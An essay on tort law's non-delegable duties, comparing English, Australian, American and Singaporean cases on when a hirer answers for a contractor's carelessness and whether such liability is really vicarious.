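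*Lipe* raises the same worry on a much larger scale. The jury found C.H. Robinson negligent and also found that the driver was its "borrowed employee", meaning that he worked under the broker's control although the carrier employed him. If that finding survives, the broker could be liable for 68 percent in total, made up of its own 23 percent and the driver's 45 percent. The plaintiffs said the driver had told the broker he was too sick to go on. C.H. Robinson denies this. It says that after the carrier reported that the driver had stopped, it rescheduled the load for four days later and did not know he had kept driving. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes brokers as walking a "tightrope" between proper oversight and operational control. Written safety policies can also be used against companies. Claims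 Journal's *Montgomery v. Caribe Increases Litigation Activity, Not Shipper Exposure* (2026) expects plaintiffs to ask for internal policies to argue that the companies took on extra responsibilities.

One reply is that indifference is also risky. In Transport Topics' *Jury Finds Freight Broker Liable for $23.8 Million Fatality Award*, the attorney Ronald Usem warns that a broker who is oblivious or indifferent to a carrier's safety record could itself be negligent. A broker can also vet carriers thoroughly before hiring them without telling any driver what to do. And under § 414, at least as Illinois reads it, a hirer who keeps control is liable only for using it carelessly. But none of this removes the risk that a hirer will supervise closely enough to become the worker's employer, and so be vicariously liable even if the supervision was excellent.

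How often each kind of hirer loses in court determines which effect is larger. Suppose a job carries a 1 percent chance that the contractor carelessly causes a £1 million accident, and supervision would halve that chance. Suppose also that a hirer who stays away has to pay after 5 percent of accidents, and one who supervises has to pay after 30 percent. Staying away costs the hirer £500 on average, while supervising costs £1,500 plus the supervisor's wages. The hirer has a financial reason to stay away, although supervision would prevent £5,000 of expected harm. If courts made hirers who stay away pay after more than 15 percent of accidents, supervising would lead to a smaller legal bill. A hirer who had to pay for every accident the contractor carelessly caused would cut its expected legal bill from £10,000 to £5,000 by supervising.

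## The view that some duties stay with the person who owes them

Some judges say that a hirer who is liable under a non-delegable duty has broken its own duty, and is not answering for somebody else's mistake. On their view, the law required the hirer to see that whoever did the work took care, and the contractor did not.

In *Woodland*, the school swimming case, Sumption said that the council would be liable for its own breach whether its duty covered only the work of its own staff or also that of its contractors. The wider duty developed from disputes between neighbours.

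### Lord Blackburn and the shared wall

A landowner must not remove the support that a neighbour's land needs. In *Dalton v Angus* (1881), a subcontractor's excavations made the adjoining land subside. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held both the landowner and the main contractor liable. Lord Blackburn said that a person who orders work, "the doing of which casts on him a duty", cannot escape that duty by giving the work to a contractor.

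*Dalton* was a nuisance case, but two years later, in *Hughes v Percival*, Blackburn applied the same idea to a duty of care. The party wall between the two houses belonged to both owners. The defendant pulled his house down and had a builder put up a new one tied into the wall, so that if either fell it would damage the other. The builder then cut into the wall carelessly, with the results already described.

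Blackburn began with the relationship between the owners. The defendant could build into the wall only because he part-owned it, and that right brought with it a duty to the other owner. In Blackburn's view, the duty required the defendant to see that the people working on the wall used reasonable skill and care, but not "absolutely to provide that no damage should come" to the wall.

### Three standards

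Suppose the wall in *Hughes* had fallen for one of three reasons. The table shows when the owner who ordered the work would be liable under each of three possible duties.

| Why the wall fell | Duty to take care oneself | Duty to ensure that care is taken | Duty to guarantee the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner gave the builder a plan he knew was wrong | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| A well-chosen builder carelessly cut too deep | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
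| The wall stood over an old well that no careful survey would have found | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

A non-delegable duty of care is the one in the middle column. *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts* (Foster 2026) distinguishes strict liability from absolute liability, which people often confuse. The hirer's liability is strict, because the hirer need not have been careless, but not absolute, because somebody must have been careless. The High Court of Australia said the same in *AA*. Judges have sometimes made the duty sound like a guarantee, as when Lord Wright in 1938 called employers "absolutely responsible" for performing theirs. English law does impose something close to a guarantee in a few places, such as the Nuclear Installations Act 1965.

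The difference between the first two columns affects what the parties argue about in court. The freight brokers' victims had to find out what the broker knew about a carrier and when. Under a duty to ensure care, the broker's knowledge doesn't matter. Foster quotes the judge, Simpson, in a 2023 New South Wales appeal about a labour-hire firm, which employs workers and sends them to other businesses. Simpson said that if the other business carelessly injures the worker, the firm cannot defend itself by showing that it did what it could to check the workplace or that it had no chance to prevent the accident. Those facts can still affect how the two businesses divide the damages.

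The name "non-delegable" is misleading, because the hirer is free to delegate the work. In the High Court of Australia's *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Montgomery* (2007), Chief Justice Gleeson contrasted these duties with ones that a particular person must perform personally, perhaps because somebody has placed trust in that person. Handing over a task of that kind is itself a breach, whereas the owner in *Hughes* did nothing wrong by hiring a builder.

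### Mines and railway yards

Employers' duties to their workers developed differently. English judges had held since the nineteenth century that an employer was not vicariously liable when one employee carelessly injured another, a rule known as the doctrine of common employment. An injured miner could sue the careless fellow worker, who was unlikely to have much money, but could not hold the mine owner liable for that worker's negligence.

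In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938), the House of Lords avoided the defence of common employment by holding that a mine owner personally owes the miners a safe system of work. If the manager running the pit sets up a dangerous system, the owner has broken its own duty, so the defence does not apply. Lord Macmillan added that an owner without technical qualifications had to leave technical management to someone qualified, but was still responsible for it. So the law could require a person to delegate and still hold that person liable for the delegate's carelessness.

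The judges kept the exception narrow. Lord Wright said that a fellow worker's casual carelessness, such as misusing equipment that was in good condition, did not breach the owner's duty, so the doctrine of common employment still blocked those claims. The judges also described the duty inconsistently. Lord Macmillan called it the owner's own obligation and then, in the same passage, said the owner was "vicariously responsible" for the person appointed to perform it.

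Parliament abolished common employment in 1948, but the employer's duty that had worked around it remained, and the House of Lords applied that duty to independent contractors in 1987. *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* (2015), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, remarks that Lady Hale and another judge who noticed this history "seem unperturbed" by it. It also cites Lord Justice Sedley's warning against importing a "palliative concept" into other relationships. A rule that began as a workaround may still be a good one, but *Wilsons* is weaker evidence than it looks that an employer's duty is special by nature, since the judges had a pressing reason to say it was.

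The Australian case that supplied the modern test, *Anastasios Kondis v State Transport Authority*, also concerned a workplace. In March 1975, a worker at the Jolimont Railway Yards bent down to pick something up under a crane, and a metal rod fell on him. His employer had hired the crane from another firm, whose employee was operating it. The parties argued about vicarious liability, but in 1984 Justice Mason decided the case on another ground. He reasoned that if the duty to provide a safe system of work belongs to the employer, it cannot matter whether the employer gives the job to an employee or to a contractor.

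Mason then asked what the other duties of this kind had in common, including those owed by hospitals, schools, people who invite visitors onto their premises and a landlord who had undertaken to renew a tenant's roof. In each case, he said, the person who owed the duty had undertaken care or assumed a particular responsibility for safety, which is the test now familiar from *AA*. The person affected could therefore reasonably expect due care.

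### Whether anyone can ensure that someone else is careful

Gleeson thought that a duty to ensure care often makes no sense. In 2001, Leslie Montgomery fell into a pit on a Sydney footpath after workers for a council's contractor laid carpet over its broken cover. He settled with the contractor for $50,000. The trial judge valued his injuries at more than five times that and held the council liable for breaking a non-delegable duty. The High Court of Australia reversed the decision and sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the council's own officers had been careless.

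A council cannot ensure that workmen never put a carpet in the wrong place. Gleeson asked how a hospital could ensure that a surgeon is never careless. If it can't, he wrote, the law is imposing "a duty to do the impossible", and may be making an unacknowledged exception to the general rule about contractors.

This is a good objection to the word "ensure", but it does not defeat the idea behind it. People often undertake to do things they cannot fully control. A roofer who promises to finish by 1 June cannot control the tile supplier, but the promise still means that the roofer will be in breach, and will have to pay, if the roof is late.

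Sumption relied on this comparison with contract. Someone who contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does it will take care. If the roofer gives the leadwork to a subcontractor who leaves a gap, and rain ruins the bedroom ceiling, the householder can sue the roofer, even if the subcontractor had excellent references. Apart from the fees, Sumption saw little difference between a fee-paying school and a state school doing the same job.

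Lady Hale, who agreed with Sumption, made the point with three imaginary ten-year-olds, each injured in a careless swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, so she benefits from a contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's state-funded school uses a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she has no claim against the school. Hale thought, plausibly, that an ordinary person would find the difference in their positions baffling.

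*Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* argues that liability for contractors causes few difficulties in contract law but many in tort, and that lawyers cannot solve the tort problems by borrowing the contract answer. The roofer agreed to the promise, set a price for it and could have offered a narrower one, such as a promise only to find the householder a leadworker. The council in Montgomery's case had promised him nothing, which is an obvious reason for caution about the comparison. The comparison does answer Gleeson's complaint about impossibility, because it shows that a person can sensibly owe a duty of this kind, but a court cannot use it to decide who owes such a duty without having made a promise.

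### Why only some duties

If every duty of care included a duty to see that contractors were careful, the general rule would disappear. Sumption called this the main problem in the area. He ruled out the simplest solution, making the duty depend on how risky the work is, because ordinary negligence law already demands more care when the risk is greater. Judges have offered at least four other solutions.

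One explanation is that the special duties are positive. Most duties of care require people only to avoid hurting others, while a school must actively protect its pupils. But parents must protect their children too, and Sumption accepted that they would not normally be liable for a swimming instructor's carelessness. He said expressly that a positive duty is not necessarily a non-delegable one. *Hughes* is also hard to explain this way, because the owner chose to rebuild, and his duty in rebuilding looks much like the ordinary duty not to damage other people's property.

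Another answer is that the duty comes from a relationship that existed before the accident. This fits employers and schools well, and explains why a stranger on the pavement may have a weaker claim than an employee. It is less helpful with neighbours, who may share only a boundary. It also cannot explain why English courts have held highway authorities liable for their contractors since the 1890s. Montgomery might well have won in England, although a pedestrian there has no more of a relationship with the authority than he had with his council.

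Control of land better explains the duties owed to neighbours. The owner decides whether anyone digs beside the boundary, and the person next door cannot prevent it. In 1994 Australia's highest court applied this reasoning to an occupier who lets someone carry out a dangerous activity on the premises. But control of land does not explain why the labour-hire firm is liable when its worker is hurt on a site it does not control, or why the council in *Woodland* was answerable for lessons at a pool away from school premises. Sumption replied that such cases depend on control over the victim, and that a defendant may be liable "in spite of the fact that he may have none" over the surroundings. This accounts for the school cases, but only by using "control" to mean control over a person there and control over land in the neighbour cases.

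Reasonable expectation is the least useful part of Mason's test. Anyone, including Montgomery, could reasonably expect people working on a footpath to cover holes properly. The expectation would pick out the special cases only if it were that the defendant will answer for its contractors. Two Australian judges, Edelman and Steward, said something like this in 2023, in a passage that Foster quotes, when they wrote that the victim might reasonably expect that the defendant "has assumed that higher duty". But most people have no view about which duties a hospital has assumed, and a lawyer's expectation depends on what the courts have already decided. In *AA*, the sentence in which six of the seven High Court of Australia judges recorded their agreement on Mason's test leaves out expectation, though the leading judgment quotes it elsewhere.

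Some judges combine these answers by saying that the defendant has assumed responsibility for the contractor's care. This is natural when a hospital admits a patient, but much less so when the defendant never agreed to anything and the court, in Sumption's word, has "imputed" the assumption to him. *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* rejects both this explanation and the one based on contract. Imputing an assumption does seem to restate the court's conclusion more than justify it.

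The best argument for the view relies on both the defendant's prior relationship with the victim and its control over them. If a defendant takes on a task for a particular person who has little or no say in who performs it, it is reasonable that the defendant cannot end its responsibility by picking a substitute. This covers pupils, patients and workers like the man under the crane. But two of the judges in an earlier Australian school case, whom Sumption quotes, warned that a relationship with these features does not necessarily create a non-delegable duty.

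It also leaves out the neighbours Blackburn began with. Mason thought Blackburn's statement in *Dalton* could not apply to ordinary duties of care, and said that cases like *Dalton* might rest on "rather different foundations", as the High Court of Australia recalled in 2007. Sumption still treats Blackburn as the source of the doctrine, and explains the neighbour cases by the defendant's occupation of the land. But he sets aside the cases about hazardous work and public roads, and suspects that their justification, "if there is one", lies in public policy. The passer-by hit by the tile was in nobody's care and had no earlier dealings with the householder, so that claim would probably have to rest on public policy too.

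## The view that these duties are vicarious liability under another name

If only public policy can justify making the householder pay the passer-by, it may be more honest for a court to say that the householder is liable for the roofer's carelessness, without suggesting that the householder did anything wrong. Much of this argument goes back to Glanville Williams's 1956 article "Liability for Independent Contractors".

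Williams was criticising judges such as Lord Greene and Lord Denning, who had said that a hospital is responsible for whoever it gets to treat its patients. According to Sumption, Williams complained that they asserted a non-delegable duty without explaining why it arose. Such reasoning easily becomes circular: the hirer must pay for the contractor's carelessness because the duty is non-delegable, and the duty is non-delegable because the hirer must pay.

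The language of fault makes this harder to notice. Lord Wright said in *Wilsons* that failing to perform the mine owner's duty was "the employer's personal negligence", even though the owner might have appointed an excellent manager and done nothing careless. The Law of Negligence Review's *Non-Delegable Duties and Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of a 2002 Australian report by a panel under Justice Ipp, explains that courts typically don't specify the steps a hirer must take to perform a duty "to see that care is taken", although the wording suggests that taking the right steps would be enough. Judges who think they have found a kind of fault then see no need to ask whether strict liability is justified.

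Even judges who insist on the distinction sometimes give reasons that would equally support vicarious liability. Sumption observed in *Woodland* that until fairly recently schools used their own staff for most of the work they now contract out, and were vicariously liable for those staff. Four judges of Australia's highest court wrote in 2024, in a passage Foster quotes, that under either doctrine the law makes the defendant "the insurer of some activity even when it is performed by another".

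Gray (2017), in *Reinvigorating Non-delegable Duties in Australia?*, goes further and argues that the duties are no longer needed. Until the House of Lords recognised a general duty of care in 1932, victims could sue in negligence only within certain established relationships. A victim might therefore have had no claim against a contractor, who was a stranger, but could still sue their own employer or neighbour. Victims can now sue the contractor, so Gray is right that this reason for the duties has gone, but suing a contractor who has no money is of little use to the victim.

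### Deciding the matter openly

The American Law Institute classifies most non-delegable duties as vicarious liability. Its Second Restatement separates rules about a hirer's own carelessness, such as § 411 on choosing a contractor, from exceptions that apply whether or not the hirer was at fault (§§ 416 to 429). It describes these exceptions as rules of vicarious liability, and the Third Restatement treats them in much the same way. This classification is the background to Kennard's description of the rule for dangerous work, and to the decision in *Srithong* that the mall owner's liability for the leaking tar was vicarious.

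A court that admits it is imposing strict liability must give reasons. A common one is enterprise risk, the idea that whoever benefits from a business should bear the harm it predictably causes. The Ipp panel pointed out that this fits badly with the employer's right to reclaim the damages from the careless employee, because an employer who gets all the money back has not borne the risk. For that reason, the panel said, many people see vicarious liability simply as a form of insurance for victims.

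Loss-spreading is another reason for liability, but it applies more strongly to some hirers than to others. Suppose again that one roofing job in 2,000 injures somebody and the average injury costs £200,000. A hardware chain that sells 10,000 roofs a year can expect five injuries and £1 million in damages, which it can cover by adding £100 to each bill. A householder who orders one roof in 20 years has no customers to pass the cost to and would have to buy insurance. A court that reasoned openly from loss-spreading might therefore hold the chain liable but not the householder, whereas an exception based on danger or on possession of land covers both.

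In 2015 an Australian royal commission on child sexual abuse argued openly for strict liability, recommending legislation to impose it on six kinds of institution, including schools and religious organisations. Gray reports the commission's reasons, which were that victims would be compensated, institutions could spread the loss through insurance, and liability would make them manage themselves better. Justice Windeyer had made a similar point about hazardous undertakings in 1969, writing that strict liability is neither surprising nor unjust when insurance against every sort of liability is commonplace (quoted in Foster).

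Calling the liability vicarious does not settle how much of it there should be. Williams and Gray wanted less of it, while the royal commission wanted more. The Ipp panel criticised the courts' reasoning, but declined to draw up a list of non-delegable duties and left their future to the courts.

### Replies to the critics

Sumption thought Williams's criticism unfair because the facts of the hospital cases made it reasonably clear why the duty was non-delegable. This is only a partial answer, because a judge still has to say which facts matter, the patients' helplessness or the hospital's acceptance of them for treatment, before anyone can apply the rule to a school or a prison. *Woodland* did much to settle that by listing the features of the cases about people in the defendant's care. It did nothing similar for dangerous work or public roads, where Sumption himself doubted that there was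 a justification, so Williams's criticism still largely applies there.

Witting (2006), in *Breach of the Non-Delegable Duty*, offers a fuller defence, arguing that non-delegable duties and vicarious liability differ in structure. He quotes several leading textbooks that agree with the critics, including John Fleming's, which calls the duty a "disguised form of vicarious liability".

Witting's main example is *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas*, a House of Lords case about a window cleaner who worked from sills high above the ground. His employer had not told him to test the windows and had not thought to provide wedges to keep them from closing. The employer was liable, although there was no careless third person whose tort it could be answering for. Witting concludes that the duty cannot be vicarious. But a critic can reply that an employer who ignores an obvious danger is negligent,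 so an ordinary duty of care would have produced the same result. The case does little to settle the dispute, which is about hirers who were careful.

Witting's argument about profit is also weak. He says employers pay for their employees' torts because they stand to profit from the work, whereas hospitals and schools may make no profit. Yet English courts held a voluntary hospital vicariously liable for its radiographer in 1942, so vicarious liability does not depend on profit either.

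A better reply draws on the barrister Thea Wilson's review of the English cases since *Woodland*, which explains that vicarious liability depends on the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, while a non-delegable duty depends on the defendant's relationship with the victim. In *Carr v Brands Transport* (2022), the sole director of a haulage company suffered a catastrophic brain injury when he fell from a car transporter, apparently after leaning on a safety rail that gave way. A contractor who served as the company's transport director had been negligent. The judge held that the company was not vicariously liable for the contractor but had breached a non-delegable duty to the injured man, who was also its employee. The judge put 40 percent of the blame on the injured man, which is hard to reconcile with Witting's view that contributory negligence has no proper place in most of these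 cases.

The two relationships can also make different defendants liable. Carter Newell's *Whose Worker Is It Anyway?* describes a New South Wales decision about a labour-hire worker. If the business that borrows such a worker takes full practical control of them, it becomes vicariously liable for the worker's negligence instead of the labour-hire firm. The firm keeps its non-delegable duty to the workers it sends out because it still employs them.

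Suppose a swimming instructor carelessly knocks over both a pupil and a parent who has come to watch. If the school employs the instructor, both can sue the school. If the instructor is a contractor, the pupil can rely on the school's non-delegable duty, but the parent probably cannot. Merging non-delegable duties with vicarious liability would therefore mean either giving the parent a claim or keeping a special rule for pupils. A critic could accept the special rule and still call the liability vicarious, but that label would not show that the outcome depends on whether the claimant is a pupil.

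Defenders of a separate doctrine have the stronger argument when the injured person is a pupil, patient or employee, but the critics have the stronger one when roofing work injures a passer-by, because the householder who is made to pay has no special relationship with that person. Foster notes that Justice Kirby of the High Court of Australia adopted the scholar John Murphy's view that these duties all involve an assumed responsibility to act. That view fits a school well, but it doesn't fit a householder who has only ordered a new roof.

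### What section 5Q was meant to prevent

The Ipp panel's task was to find ways to limit liability for injuries, and it worried that claimants would use non-delegable duties to avoid the limits it proposed. Suppose a statute limiting damages for negligence reduces a patient's damages from $500,000 to $350,000. If a hospital employee was careless, the hospital is vicariously liable for what the employee owes, which is $350,000. If a contractor was careless in the same way, the patient could sue the hospital for breaching its own duty. The panel believed that such a duty was not a duty of care, so the limits for negligence would not apply and the hospital would owe the full $500,000. The patient would get $150,000 more because the careless person was a contractor and not an employee.

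The panel recommended treating the two kinds of liability as "equivalent in all respects". Section 5Q of New South Wales' *Civil Liability Act 2002* is narrower, covering only the "extent" of the defendant's liability. Courts must determine that extent as though the defendant were vicariously liable for the negligence of whoever did the work. They still decide in the usual way whether the duty exists, whether the defendant breached it and whether the breach caused the harm.

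It is doubtful that the loophole existed. In *AA*, the leading judgment of the High Court of Australia rejected the panel's premise and called a non-delegable duty "a creature of the law of negligence". If that is right, limits on damages for negligence may have covered these claims anyway. The judges did not have to decide this, because section 5Q applies either way.

The label still changed the award in *AA*, but in the opposite direction from the one the panel feared. The trial judge had held a Catholic diocese vicariously liable for a priest's sexual assaults on a boy and awarded $636,480. The statutory limits on damages do not apply to a person's liability for a sexual assault "committed by the person", and New South Wales courts had treated an employer's vicarious liability as falling within that exception. By the time the case reached the High Court, vicarious liability was no longer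 available because the priest was not an employee. The diocese was liable instead for its own failure to ensure care. Because the diocese had not committed an assault, the limits applied and the award fell by about 47 percent, to $335,960.

Section 5Q did not restore the higher figure, because the court decided whether the Act applied before it turned to the section. In any case, the section refers to vicarious liability for negligence, not assault. Even this difference between the two labels may not last. Foster points out that Edelman, one of the judges, doubted whether vicariously liable employers should escape the limits. If other judges agree, the award will be the same under either label.

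### Where the label changes the result

The table compares the two ways of classifying a hirer's liability. "Delegate" here means whoever does the work, whether an employee, a contractor or a volunteer.

| Question | If the liability is vicarious | If the hirer breached its own duty | Is the difference real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the delegate have owed the victim a duty? | Yes | No, but the delegate must have been careless | Yes |
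| Does the delegate's immunity protect the hirer? | Sometimes | Usually not | For some immunities |
| How much of the damages does the hirer owe? | The delegate's whole share | Depends on the statute | Only if a statute makes it so |
| Do limits on damages apply? | Usually as they would to the delegate | Depends on the statute | Only if a statute makes it so |
| Can a faultless hirer recover the money from the delegate? | Usually | Usually | Mostly verbal |
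| Does the hirer owe punitive damages? | Courts differ | Courts differ | Mostly verbal |

The clearest difference is who must owe the duty. Sumption notes that a defendant can be vicariously liable without owing the relevant duty, as long as the wrongdoer owed it. With a non-delegable duty, the hirer must owe it, even if the delegate does not. In a 1995 case that Sumption quotes, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a hospital can be liable for its staff's negligence whether or not the staff owed the patient a duty.

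Suppose a hospital pays a consultant to plan its night shifts, and the consultant carelessly leaves a ward with no nurse. A patient falls and lies undiscovered until morning. A court might well decide that the consultant, who never dealt with patients, owed them no duty. The hospital could not then be vicariously liable, because the consultant would have committed no tort, but it would still have failed to ensure that somebody organised the ward with care. The same reasoning could matter for a delegate that cannot commit a tort, such as a machine.

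Immunity is less straightforward because some immunities only prevent a particular victim from suing. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Co.* (1928), New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer for an injury he had carelessly caused her, although she could not then have sued him. He had still committed a wrong, so the company could be vicariously liable. A statute that removes the delegate's liability altogether is a bigger problem, since it may leave nothing for the hirer to be vicariously liable for. South Australia dealt with this expressly when it protected volunteers from being sued. According to the Law of Negligence Review, its statute makes the community organisation bear the liability that the volunteer would otherwise have had.

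When a statute divides damages by fault, much can depend on the label. In *Srithong*, the damages the mall owner owed rose more than twelvefold once the appeal court called the liability vicarious. But the court could have called the duty the owner's own and still reached the higher figure. If the owner's duty was to ensure that the roofers took care, then all of the roofers' carelessness was also the owner's breach. The result depends on what the legislature meant by a defendant's share, a question that the High Court of Australia also faced in 2024 in a dispute over building defects.

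Calling these duties vicarious liability rarely affects contribution. The Ipp panel says that an employer who was not negligent can in principle recover everything from the careless employee, though some Australian statutes remove that right. A faultless hirer can usually recover from a contractor too. The exception is a delegate like the hospital's consultant, who owed the victim no duty and so has no liability to share. The hospital would have to rely on its contract with the consultant.

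Punitive damages, which Australian lawyers call exemplary damages, are meant to punish, so it would be odd to make a careful hirer pay them for something a contractor did, whichever label the court used. Some American states make employers pay punitive damages whenever their employees would have to. Others follow the Second Restatement, which generally requires more, for example that the employer approved the conduct or was reckless in hiring the person responsible. In a 2024 case about abuse in state care, Edelman described a claim under a non-delegable duty as including exemplary damages "however the claim is pleaded", which suggests he didn't think the label should decide the matter either.

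## Work too dangerous to hand over

The passer-by hit by the tile had no earlier dealings with the householder, so if the householder must answer for the roofer's carelessness, the reason probably lies in the work itself. Judges have long made an exception to the general rule for some dangerous work, which they call "extra-hazardous" or "ultra-hazardous" interchangeably, but they have had great trouble saying which work qualifies. English and Singaporean judges now think almost none does, while American courts still apply the exception to quite ordinary building jobs.

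### Streets, platforms and walls

Sumption thinks *Pickard v Smith* (1861) is the first reported case of a non-delegable duty. The tenant of a station refreshment room ordered coal. The coal merchant's men opened a cellar hatch in the platform and left it unguarded, and a passenger fell in. The tenant was liable because the delivery he ordered required opening the hatch, and an open hatch on a platform is dangerous unless guarded.

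In *Penny v Wimbledon Urban District Council* (1898), a council hired a contractor to make up a road. The contractor left a heap of soil there without a light, a pedestrian fell over it in the dark, and the council had to pay. The next year, a court held a telephone company liable for a plumber who dipped a lamp into molten solder while joining the company's cables in a street. The lamp exploded and burned a passer-by.

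These hirers had all interfered with places where the public had a right to be. Sumption points out that most of the early cases involved work that would have been a public nuisance if a statute had not authorised it. A court could therefore hold the hirer liable without deciding that danger alone is enough.

In *Bower v Peate* (1876), a contractor working on one building's foundations took away the support of the building next door and damaged it. Chief Justice Cockburn could have relied on the neighbour's right to support, but he stated a broader rule. Anyone who orders work that is bound to harm a neighbour unless somebody takes precautions must make sure that somebody takes them.

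Almost any job fits that description. In *Hughes*, Lord Blackburn supported the result but doubted the wording. Taken literally, he said, it would make a traveller who ordered horses and a coachman from an inn liable for the coachman's driving, which *Quarman* had ruled out.

### The flash in the cinema

The English Court of Appeal made danger a separate ground of liability in *Honeywill & Stein Ltd v Larkin Brothers (London's Commercial Photographers) Ltd* (1934). Honeywill had installed sound equipment in a cinema and hired Larkin, a firm of photographers, to take pictures of it for Honeywill's own business. Larkin's first picture, taken without a flash, came out badly, so the firm used the normal method for interiors, igniting magnesium powder in a tray above the lens. The powder gave off intense heat. The photographer set up on the stage and fired the flash no more than four feet from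 the curtain, which caught fire, causing £261 4s. 3d. in damage.

Honeywill paid the cinema and sued Larkin for the money. Larkin replied that Honeywill had paid voluntarily, because it was not liable to the cinema for a contractor's carelessness. The trial judge agreed, since flash photography was generally harmless. To win its appeal, Honeywill had to argue that it had been liable to the cinema.

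It succeeded. Lord Justice Slesser held that the general rule does not cover acts that by their nature involve special danger to others, and that starting fires and explosions was an obvious example. He called the flash "a dangerous operation in its intrinsic nature" (quoted in Singapore High Court, 2016). He accepted that a careful photographer would have done no harm, but said the same was true of digging beside a neighbour's house. He also reinterpreted the case of the telephone company's plumber as depending mainly on the danger of the work and not on its being in a street.

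The outcome was fair, because the careless photographers paid in the end. But the case did not involve an uncompensated victim, and nobody in it had an interest in asking how many other hirers the rule would make liable.

The Court of Appeal limited the rule 35 years later in *Salsbury v Woodland* (1969). A householder hired a contractor to take down a hawthorn tree in his garden, and the contractor carelessly brought telephone wires down into the road. Casemine's *Limitations on Vicarious Liability* explains that a motorist failed to notice the wires, and Michael Salsbury was severely injured as a result. The court held that the householder was not liable. It confined the exception to work that is "dangerous even if carried out with caution" by skilled people, whereas Slesser had thought it irrelevant whether caution could make the work safe. The court also declined to extend the highway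 cases to work merely near a road.

This counts against the passer-by, since the roofer was working beside the pavement and not on it. The passer-by has a stronger argument under *Tarry v Ashton* (1876). In that case, a lamp that hung from a house over a London street fell on a pedestrian, and the occupier was liable even though he had paid a contractor to repair it. That duty comes from having part of a building above a public street, and applies however safe the contractor's job is. It is unclear whether a court would extend it to a tile that was sound until the roofer loosened it.

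### The fire in the ball mill

In *Biffa Waste Services Ltd & Anor v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (2008), Justice Ramsey of the English High Court had to decide who should pay for a fire at an unfinished recycling plant in Leicester. The fire started in the ball mill, a large rotating drum in which about 50 tonnes of steel balls break up household waste. Bolts inside the drum kept coming loose during test runs, and the repair was to weld steel washers over the bolt heads.

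The welders were at the bottom of a long chain of contracts. Leicester City Council had contracted with one Biffa company, which passed the work to another. That company hired MEH, a German firm, to design and build the plant. MEH passed the job to an associated company, HU, which ran the site and hired the Swedish firm OT to supply the mill. OT hired two welders from Pickfords, for a total of £960, to work the weekend of 26 and 27 June 2004. OT also sent two men from another contractor to supervise. The Court of Appeal noted in *Biffa Waste Services Ltd v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH* (2008) that none of OT's employees was in Britain.

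The drum still had waste in it, so the welders needed to wet it down and keep watch for smouldering after they stopped. Pickfords' men wrote afterwards that they had hosed the whole area before their Sunday tea break and left somebody on guard. But the plant's cameras showed somebody using water for about half a minute before the welding continued, and the last two men leaving at 10 o'clock. Nobody came back to the mill's inlet until the fire broke out about 23 minutes later. The experts agreed that a spark had most probably lit waste on the far side of a grate, and that wetting and checking that side would have prevented the fire. HU was also at fault because its welding permit had not identified that hazard.

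HU and Pickfords were both insolvent, and insurance paid to rebuild the plant but not for the delay, so Biffa sued MEH and OT for its losses from the delay. Ramsey put the delay at 217 days. OT's contract with HU limited OT's liability for delay to £64,240, but Biffa had not signed that contract, and Ramsey held that the limit did not apply to Biffa's claim in tort.

Ramsey held OT liable on two grounds. OT had the right to control how the welders worked, so it was vicariously liable for them. Welding among combustible waste was also extra-hazardous, so OT would have been liable even if the welders were independent contractors. MEH was liable for HU's carelessness for the same reason. OT objected that this rule would make every firm in the chain liable, including Biffa. Ramsey accepted that several firms could owe the duty at once, but said that this would not stop a firm higher up from recovering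 from one lower down. He applied *Honeywill* because it bound him, but observed that many building jobs are potentially hazardous and that it would make more sense to demand greater care as the danger rises.

OT appealed and won on both grounds. Estates Gazette's *Biffa Waste Services Ltd and another v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese GmbH*, a report of the appeal, gives the reasons. On the first ground, the welders were skilled men with their own equipment and foreman, and supervising them was not the same as controlling them. On the second, the judges thought it irrational to count the waste that made the welding more dangerous but ignore the water that would have made it safe. According to the Singapore High Court, they compared the welding with driving, which is extremely dangerous if the driver doesn't look at the road, but nobody assesses its danger on that assumption.

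The Court of Appeal couldn't overrule *Honeywill*, so it confined the exception to work that is "exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions are taken". It said the activity to assess was simply welding in the mill, and Biffa had conceded that welding as such is not ultra-hazardous.

The point about precautions is persuasive, but it doesn't justify ignoring the waste. The judges could have assessed the risk of welding in a drum of wetted waste with someone keeping watch. OT would still have won, because those precautions would have worked. How a court describes the activity could matter in other cases, such as welding inside a fuel tank, where even careful work may leave a serious risk of explosion. A court that describes the activity only as "welding" leaves that risk out of its assessment.

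*Biffa* was also an odd case for settling the position of injured bystanders, who have no chance to bargain with anyone in the chain. The claimants were companies that had negotiated contracts about delay and had agreed to a limit on their claim against MEH.

### Danger that care cannot remove

In 2011 a Singapore couple had their house demolished. Their neighbours' house was about six metres away and two metres down the slope. Debris bounced off the boundary wall into the neighbours' property, breaking windows and air-conditioning units. The trial judge ordered the contractor, Esthetix, to pay $136,796, but it was in financial trouble, so the neighbours pursued the couple. The couple had checked that Esthetix held the right building licence and had asked friends and the project's architect about the contractor.

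In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Ng Huat Seng and another v Munib Mohammad Madni and another* (2017), Chief Justice Menon dismissed the claim and left open whether Singapore has an exception for ultra-hazardous work. He preferred the *Biffa* version if it does, because the older one made it hard to separate special dangers from ordinary ones, since even driving or charging a phone can be disastrous if done carelessly. He suggested considering whether a material risk of exceptionally serious harm remains despite reasonable care, how bad that harm could be, and how far care can reduce the risk. Builders demolish houses routinely, and nothing suggested that careful demolition leaves a risk of that kind.

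It is hard to find work that counts as extra-hazardous. Menon suggested explosives and extremely hazardous chemicals, but added that some uses of them might not qualify. The Singapore High Court knew of no Singapore case in which a court had applied the exception. In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), the leading English case on fireworks, a man was badly hurt while helping contractors with a pyrotechnic display. The Court of Appeal held the club liable for its own carelessness and did not need to decide whether the display was extra-hazardous.

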